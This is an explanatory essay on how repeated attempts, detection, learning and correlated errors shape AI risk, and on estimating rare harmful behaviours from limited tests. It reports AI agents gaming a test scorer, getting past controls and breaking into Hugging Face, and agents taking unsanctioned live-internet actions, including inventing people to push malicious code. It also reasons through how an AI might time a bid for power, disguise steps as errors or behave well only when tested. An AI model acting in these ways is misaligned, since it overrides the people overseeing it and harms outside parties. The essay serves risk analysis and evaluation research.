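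More capable models gained less from making ten short attempts instead of one long one. On all five benchmarks, the advantage of ten attempts tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts.

Letting a model submit several answers within a single attempt also helped. From the first submission to the last, the success rate rose by amounts ranging from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. A model that is told an answer is wrong can rule it out and keep looking, whereas a separate attempt might repeat the mistake.

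More compute did not fully make up for less capability. At large compute budgets, newer models solved harder tasks than older ones did. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of the others. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so a different way of running the older models might have produced better results.

The cybersecurity tests used AISI's 32-step network and 71 separate challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested on the challenges were still improving at the token limit, so longer attempts would probably have solved more of them. The comparison between one long attempt and ten short ones did not include these tests, so it is unclear how much fresh starts help with cyberattacks.

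### What an attempt costs

The price of an attempt determines whether repetition can substitute for capability in practice. AISI estimates that an Opus 4.6 run at its 20-hour network attack costs $85. If cost grew in proportion to task length, an attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $680. The 22 attempts needed with κ at 0.7 would then cost about $15,000, and the 710 needed under the half-life rule would cost about $480,000. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $24,000 for the same task. On these rough figures, repetition would be cheaper than hiring someone in the first case but not the second, though failed attempts might end early and cost less.

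METR has measured the value of spending more on a real problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other operating costs. The models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 to gain each further 1% in speed.

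The models were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

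## When is a failed attempt cheap, and when do attempts count separately?

The second premise of the argument is that attempts are many and cheap. So far, "cheap" has referred to money, such as the $85 cost of one run at AISI's network, but something other than money often limits the number of attempts. The four-digit lock from the earlier examples would probably open within 30,000 random guesses. A bank card also has a four-digit code, but if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, and a faster computer won't help.

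Here, a failed attempt is *cheap* if it leaves the next attempt possible and no less likely to succeed, so even a $10,000 attempt can be cheap for someone with plenty of money. An attempt that costs a few cents is not cheap if its failure gets the attacker caught or shows the defender what to repair.

The argument also depends on the attempts counting separately. A thousand attempts that all fail for the same reason may give little more chance of success than one. The calculations in this section use invented numbers to show how the result changes with how cheap failed attempts are and how independent the attempts are. They don't estimate any real risk.

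### When a failure can end the series

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failure ends the series with probability d, because somebody notices and stops the attacker. Let P be the chance that the series eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without ending the series, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance P. Therefore

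P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P,

which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table shows the result for p = 0.1%, with no limit on money or computing power.

| Chance that a failure ends the series (d) | Average number of attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% |

When p is much smaller than d, the attacker gets about 1/d attempts on average. The response determines this number, and buying more computers doesn't increase it.

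A failed attempt ends the series only if defenders notice it and then stop the attacker, so d, the chance that a failure ends the series, is zero if nobody responds. If defenders notice half of all failures but only one response in fifty works, d is 1%.

The formula also assumes that the response takes effect before the next attempt. AI systems can make many attempts at once, so this assumption may fail badly. With d at 10%, the chance of eventual success is about 1% if the assumption holds, but about 64% if the attacker can make another 1,000 attempts before the response takes effect.

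Detection also affects the shape of the danger threshold. Dividing P by 1 − P shows that the odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by d. With d at 1%, retrying multiplies the odds by 100. If p follows the logistic curve from the earlier calculation, the threshold moves down by 4.6/b, where b is the steepness of the curve, and its width stays at 4.39/b, the same as with one attempt. A large fixed budget of attempts made the threshold about 30% narrower, but that narrowing disappears here because the number of attempts depends on luck.

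### Many people who could act

If ten attackers each have an independent 9% chance of eventually succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. Catching attackers one at a time therefore works less well as their number grows. But if the first detected failure leads to a repair that blocks all ten, their attempts count as a single series, and their combined chance of success falls to 9%.

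Many people may be able to cause a disaster without wanting to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which anyone can take some action alone and everyone wants the best for all. Each person estimates the action's value as V + e, where V is the true value and e is a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that one person acts by mistake is

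p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. With N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles, and one goes ahead after the other nineteen decide against it.

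Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Although the average estimate of a larger group tends to be closer to the truth, its most optimistic estimate tends to be further from it, and the most optimistic person decides what happens. The group therefore acts too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or biased towards action. The problem is worse for irreversible acts. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who expected little harm, for it to happen.

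Because of the curse, k depends on how many people can act, including those who would never intend harm. A tool that makes an existing act easier can raise the risk by increasing that number, even if it doesn't make anyone's attempt more likely to succeed. Detecting failures doesn't help much if the first person to go ahead is likely to succeed.

People may be much less likely to misjudge an act that is obviously catastrophic. On the same bell curve, only about one person in 32,000 would misjudge an act that is harmful by four standard deviations. But if 10,000 people could do it, there is about a 27% chance that at least one would. Real errors of judgement may not follow a bell curve at such extremes, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

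Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, for example by following a majority vote or requiring a higher estimate before acting. If true values vary around zero as much as the errors do, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not favour this rule, since mavericks and dissidents seem to have started much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action strongly enough to partly correct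 for the curse. The historical objection is also weaker for acts that could do irreversible harm, because a good average record doesn't compensate for a disaster that prevents any further attempts.

### A thousand attempts at the same plan

So far, the errors and attempts have been independent. Suppose instead that an attacker's plan has a 90% chance of being unworkable, in which case every attempt fails. If the plan is workable, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The overall chance of success on one attempt is then 0.1%, and 1,000 attempts give one expected success, as in the original example. But the chance of at least one success in those 1,000 attempts is only about 10%.

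The expected number of successes is still one, because a workable plan would produce about ten. The table shows what happens if the attacker divides the 1,000 attempts among several plans, each with an independent 90% chance of being unworkable.

| Number of plans | Attempts at each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 62% |
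| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 63% |

Someone who wants a single success should therefore vary the plan. Repeated failure is also a reason to switch, because after 100 failures at one plan, the chance that it is workable has dropped from 10% to about 4%.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not vary the plans much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On the set with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. When both models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different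 companies with different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is closer to repeated attempts because an applicant needs only one firm to say yes. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a model chosen at random, the share was about 20%, roughly what we would expect from five or six independent firms. Some of the agreement between the rankings may be justified, since an unsuitable applicant ought to rank low everywhere.

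*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people, according to the paper. By the standard formula for averages, three forecasters with that high a correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Correlated mistakes matter less when one success is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and someone who can check the answers needs only one to be right.

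Even the 98.4% is lower than independent failures would give. If every model had been right only half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on about 1 question in 33,000, but they all failed on about 1 in 60. Forecasts of pass@k that assume independence within each task can account for hard questions, but not for a mistaken idea that makes every attempt at a task fail.

These studies all measured answers to questions, so they don't show how often different systems would fail at a dangerous act for the same reason. But their results make it unsafe to assume that a second model's attempt is independent of the first's, or that monitoring models make independent errors. Three monitoring models that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones.

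### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

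Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had records of about 1,300 agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so some of their counts are approximate.

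The 1,200 agents were too similar to count as anything close to 1,200 independent trials. About 90% were copies of one internal research model, and about 10% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had similar tasks. Many of those tasks were impossible to complete as intended, so many of the agents began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents also shared the mistaken belief, after reading the benchmark's paper, that an automated scorer would check their records for cheating. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce a passing answer without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI ran no such check. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. Adding more agents with the same belief would not have given the group another independent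 chance of discovering the mistake.

Successes spread in the same way. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it and told the rest. The share of agents on the board that were taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Counting each participant as a separate successful attacker would greatly overstate how likely an isolated agent was to find a way in, because one discovery had raised every agent's chance at once.

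At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigation identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside cause but don't know what it was. An event like this can end hundreds of attempts at once, no matter how independent their plans were.

Communication also made the group more capable. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active and tried to reduce duplicate work. Agents specialised, shared tools and told one another what had failed. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

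Some agents took risks that made sense only for the group. Agents with little of their computing budget left agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Several crashed or broke their own runs this way. They could not recover, but the group lost little, so how much a failed attempt matters can depend on whether one counts agents or groups.

The attack is therefore easier to understand as one or a few large attempts, each with a much higher p, than as hundreds of small ones. If a thousand agents acting independently each have a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A thousand agents working together might have a 5% chance or a 95% chance, and knowing p for a lone agent isn't enough to tell which. The agents broke into several systems while looking for a general way to deceive the scorer, but they didn't find one during the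 period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

### Learning from failure, and hiding it

The message board let agents learn from one another's failures, while OpenAI and Hugging Face could learn from the incidents they noticed. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet and fails |
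| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information that other agents had left |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and makes repairs |
| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents begin to get past the controls by a new route |
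| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the connection and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Some of the failures and partial successes were visible, but noticing them didn't stop the series, so d stayed low for weeks. The repairs in early July closed one route, but agents found another within about two days of the restart.

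A small difference in learning can greatly change the chance that a series of attempts ever succeeds. Suppose again that p starts at 0.1%. Without learning, it takes 693 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns from each failure and p rises by 1% of its current value each time, it takes about 210. If defenders learn more than the attacker and p instead falls by 1% of its current value each time, even unlimited attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, because the chances on each attempt (0.1%, 0.099%, 0.098% and so on) never add up to more than 10%.

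Failures count as cheap only in the first two cases. In the third, the attacker can always try again, but each attempt is less likely to succeed than the last. This decline limits the attacker about as much as a 1% chance of being stopped after each failure.

Attackers can avoid teaching defenders anything by practising in private. Someone with a copy of the target's software can fail a thousand times on their own computer without setting off an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p), and each failure against the real target has a 10% chance of ending the series, so the chance of eventual success is about 1%. If the attacker can first make 1,000 private attempts, and a method that works on the copy has a 50% chance of working on the real target, the chance of success rises to about 32% with only one public attempt.

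Practice helps less when nobody can build a good copy of the target, or when the attacker can't tell in private whether an attempt would have worked. An attack that depends on how particular people react is hard to rehearse fully. When attackers can rehearse, defenders who see few failed attacks can't conclude that few people have tried.

Failures in public can also go without an effective response. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995. According to *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the Center for a New American Security's introduction to its study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, the cult had already carried out attacks with chemical and biological weapons. Whatever response those attacks drew didn't prevent the one in Tokyo. Less is known about the earlier attacks, so it's hard to say how many attempts the cult had made by then. Counting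 only the known attacks would leave out any that failed unnoticed, and so make the cult's success rate look higher than it was.

### Would an AI system get a second bid for power?

The attempts so far have mostly been attacks by people, or by agents trying to score well on a test. An AI system might also act against its developers to gain lasting control over them, for example by spreading to computers they can't reach and preventing them from shutting it down. Such an attempt could be an exception to the argument about repeated attempts, because failure would expose the system, and its developer could then shut it down or retrain it. Since all copies share the same parameters, one copy's failure could discredit every other copy. With d close to 1, the system would have one attempt, and P would be little more than p.

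A system that understood this would have a reason to wait. Suppose it values a successful bid at 1, getting caught at 0 and its present situation at 0.4. It would do better to wait while p is below 40% and to act once p is higher. As its capability grew, the chance of catastrophe would stay at zero and then jump to 40%, with no earlier failures to warn anyone. The threshold would come from the system's decision, so it would exist even if p rose smoothly.

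The chance of success an AI system needs before it acts depends on what it expects from waiting. If its developer plans to replace it next month and it values its present situation at only 0.05, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1, a 5% chance of success would be enough. Such a system might try early and fail, which would warn people. Instead of waiting or making an open attempt, a system could also take small steps that each look like an ordinary error, so that a failed step exposes little.

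The July incident gives some support to the claim that exposure ends a series of attempts, because the agents had no chance to continue after OpenAI linked them to the break-in. OpenAI blocked the benchmark, moved the model's saved versions into restricted storage, and stopped training and running the model and others derived from it.

However, this took four weeks from the alert of 27 June, and a failed bid for power might be more ambiguous than what OpenAI was responding to. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their efforts to solve the test, and Wijk and colleagues found no aim behind the attack beyond understanding the scorer. If an AI system tried to gain power and failed, its developer might mistake the attempt for this kind of cheating and only repair the test.

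Stopping one model also doesn't stop the others. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access, though they had not taken part in the earlier run. A developer would be even less able to stop other companies' models.

The calculation above assumes that a system loses everything if it is caught. But if a copy gives some weight to what other copies or later models might achieve, it loses less by being caught, and an attempt with a small chance of success can still look worthwhile. The agents in July were willing to risk their own tasks for the group, but they were risking a test score, so their behavior is weak evidence about what any system would do when it risked its own shutdown and retraining.

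The same formula can describe a sequence of AI models instead of attacks. Suppose each new model makes one attempt with a 10% chance of success, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads people to prevent all later ones.

| Chance that a failed bid prevents all later ones (d) | Chance that some bid eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |

The claim that a bid for power is a single attempt fits the first row, where the eventual chance is barely above the 10% for one model. The claim is plausible for a particular model whose developer recognises what happened. For AI systems in general, it requires every developer to respond, and in July 2026 one company found it hard to stop its own agents. Later models would probably also be more capable, so p would rise with each bid unless people learned enough from each failure to bring it down.

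## Can a few hundred test runs rule out a danger that appears in millions?

A developer can test a model for a dangerous behaviour a few hundred or a few thousand times before release, but people may then send the model billions of requests. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per use would almost certainly not appear in the tests, yet it would occur thousands of times after release.

### What a clean test leaves possible

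Suppose a tester makes n independent runs and none of them shows the behaviour. If the chance per run is p, a result this clean has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean runs, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any larger p would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time.

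| Clean runs | Upper limit on p | Expected events in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with 10,000 events in a million uses, but also with none, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true p may be far lower or zero.

If a single event would be a disaster, even the last row isn't good enough, because one expected event still means a 63% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident that the chance of any event in a million uses is below 5%, a tester would need about 58 million clean runs, and the same ratio of 58 tests per use applies in general.

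The chance that the next k uses all stay clean depends on which values of p seemed likely before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) after n clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the next 301 uses have an even chance of all staying clean, and the next million have a 0.03% chance. This starting assumption is too pessimistic for most behaviours, because it treats a p of 90% as just as likely as a p near zero. Someone with a good reason to think the behaviour impossible could stay confident about a million uses, but the confidence would come almost entirely from that reason rather than from the 300 runs.

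Long tasks make large tests expensive. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and three million about $500 million.

The rule also covers only requests like the ones in the test. If a tester sends one request 300 times, the limit applies to that request. If the tester sends 300 different requests once each, the limit applies to the average p over requests of that kind, and the sample could miss a few that are much more dangerous.

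### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Two requests that both failed once may have very different chances of working next time, so recording only pass or fail loses information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast what will happen with many more requests than they test. They define the *elicitation probability* of a request as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. For someone who keeps sending the same request, this is the chance of success on each attempt.

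From the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n requests, they calculate three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of the n probabilities, which shows how well the single most effective request works.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose probability exceeds some chosen level, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if each request goes in once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the usual formula for at least one success, with a different p for each attempt.

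All three depend heavily on the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the most dangerous requests that a large number of users would send. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies under fairly general conditions that the top scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which also described the best of a thousand jumps in the earlier example. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises:

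ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Among n requests, the top score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of all requests exceed. Putting 1/n into the equation and converting the score back into a probability gives

worst-query risk ≈ exp(−C·n^−s),

where C and s are positive numbers that follow from a and b. This has the same form as the law of Hu and colleagues for model size, with the number of requests in place of the number of parameters.

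The table applies the formula to an invented case in which the best of 100 requests works one time in a million and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000.

| Number of different requests | Elicitation probability of the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would very probably see no failures. But the failure probabilities already rise with the number of requests, and the forecast is based on that rise.

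Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Sampling many answers to every request would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, or the most informative word in it. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for much larger sets. They also tested a simpler method as a baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

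| Measure | Requests in the larger set | Typical error of the forecast | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 100,000 | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 10,000 to 500,000 | 20-fold | 300-fold |

These factors come from the average error on a logarithmic scale, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate them. Of the forecasts of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the 50-fold typical error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, and the errors in percentage points were always small.

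The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights a better result: forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. It also reports success with a different kind of behaviour. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, some of whose answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a developer most needs a forecast when no test request has made the model prefer the bad answer, and in those cases the paper gives errors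 of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage.

A more realistic experiment measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained useful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would elicit such information more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to judge whether an attacker with a fixed budget would do better with many requests written by Haiku, the weaker model, or fewer written by the stronger and more expensive Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100. In one case, Haiku was the better option because it could write ten times as many requests, even though Sonnet's requests were better.

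The method has serious limits as a guide to real use. It assumes the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, while real users bring new kinds of task. It also assumes users don't adapt, so it ignores attackers who read a refusal and rewrite the request. The researchers checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a billion requests would have been too expensive. The forecast line is fitted to just ten scores, so a single unusual request can change its slope.

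### Estimating p from a less safe model

Another approach is to estimate a very small p for one fixed request using a similar model that misbehaves often. Developers usually have such models, for example versions from before safety training.

Importance sampling is the standard way to do this. The tester draws answers from the less safe model and weights each harmful one by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the less safe model would. Suppose half of the less safe model's answers are harmful, and the original is a million times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate of p is then one in two million, even though the tester has never seen the original give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and, according to Pernice and Aranguri,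 needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

Pernice and Aranguri's own method mixes the scores that two models give to each possible next token. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. As they gave more weight to the original, the mixture complied with harmful requests less often, and the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line. They therefore measured the rate where compliance was common and extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

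They tried this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. It also refused some of these in all of 100,000 runs, but complied with others at least once. Their method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling did. That is a useful reduction in runs, but sorting requests into two groups is easier than measuring p accurately. The straight line is only an observation about one small model and may not hold elsewhere. Outside testers may also lack access to a less safe copy.

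If the same 30-fold saving applied to the last row of the rule-of-three table, a tester would still need 100,000 runs. The result would also be weaker evidence than three million clean runs, because it would rely on an extrapolation that could be badly wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a more ambitious project of calculating p from a network's internal workings, without finding any input that makes it fail. Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 being active is 1 in 10^40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always activate together, it is 1 in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related. The center's methods haven't beaten importance sampling in its experiments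 so far.

One reason the center wants such estimates is that a system that hides harmful aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Any number of clean runs would then limit p only for situations that the system takes for tests. The center argues that even a very careful system would occasionally mistake real use for a test or a test for real use, so its chance of a catastrophic act under test conditions would be tiny but still much higher than a harmless system's. A good enough estimate of p could reveal the difference before anyone saw a failure.

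### Rates from tests with safeguards switched off

Some unwanted behaviours now occur often enough to count directly. In late July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

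| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

So the 8% is an average over very different models. By the rule of three, the results in the last row would still be consistent with a rate of nearly 7% for the five other models combined.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, so the 10 runs were attempts, and the rate of successful harm was lower.

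AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) and had deliberately given the agents internet access. The task prompt named some systems as off limits, but according to OpenAI it didn't tell the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agents believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

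The runs weren't independent, either. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

In September, AISI published a test of similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

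The two percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If each model had 48 runs, which is only a guess from the figures, GPT-5.5's true attack rate could be as high as 6% even though it made no attacks, so it might be hardly any safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 29.2% attack rate can't be multiplied by a million uses to forecast 292,000 attacks, because most people don't ask Astra to break into networks, and those who do have to get past classifiers that AISI had switched off for the simulation. A smaller difference from normal use is that when Astra asked permission to attack, as it often did, it got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor could have said no. Astra sometimes treated that reply as approval.

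The true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated and changed its behaviour, and it might behave worse without them. Attackers may also work hard to create the conditions in which a model misbehaves.

A different test can reverse the models' ranking. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because each rate applies to a model in a particular set-up. Forecasting events in real use would require a separate rate for each kind of use and the number of times each occurs.

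The AISI results do settle one question that no clean test could, because they show that p is above zero under those conditions.

### Risk limits and the number of attempts

Whether a given p is acceptable depends on k, so a risk limit needs to specify the number of attempts or the length of time it covers. Older industries do this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that a failure which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a chance of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years on average. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

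Koessler and colleagues call limits like these *risk thresholds*, because they set how likely and how severe a harm may be. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model's developer adds safeguards or holds back a release. In 2024, AI companies mostly set capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle but harder to use, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable and a company might be tempted to produce low ones. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

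The middle step depends on how many attempts people make each year. Suppose society accepts one event per century, or 0.01 expected events a year. If people make a million relevant attempts a year, the probability per attempt, p, can be at most 1 in 100 million. If they make a billion, it can be at most 1 in 100 billion. The same model could go from acceptable to unacceptable because more people use it, even if its capabilities don't change. By the rule of three, establishing even the looser limit would take 300 million clean runs, so testing alone couldn't establish either one.

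OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyberattacks by what a model can do, without specifying how often it must succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws as the level requires, but "can" could mean once in 1,000 tries or nearly every time. The difference may not matter for Astra, given its record on Zero Energy, but it would matter for a model that had just begun to succeed.

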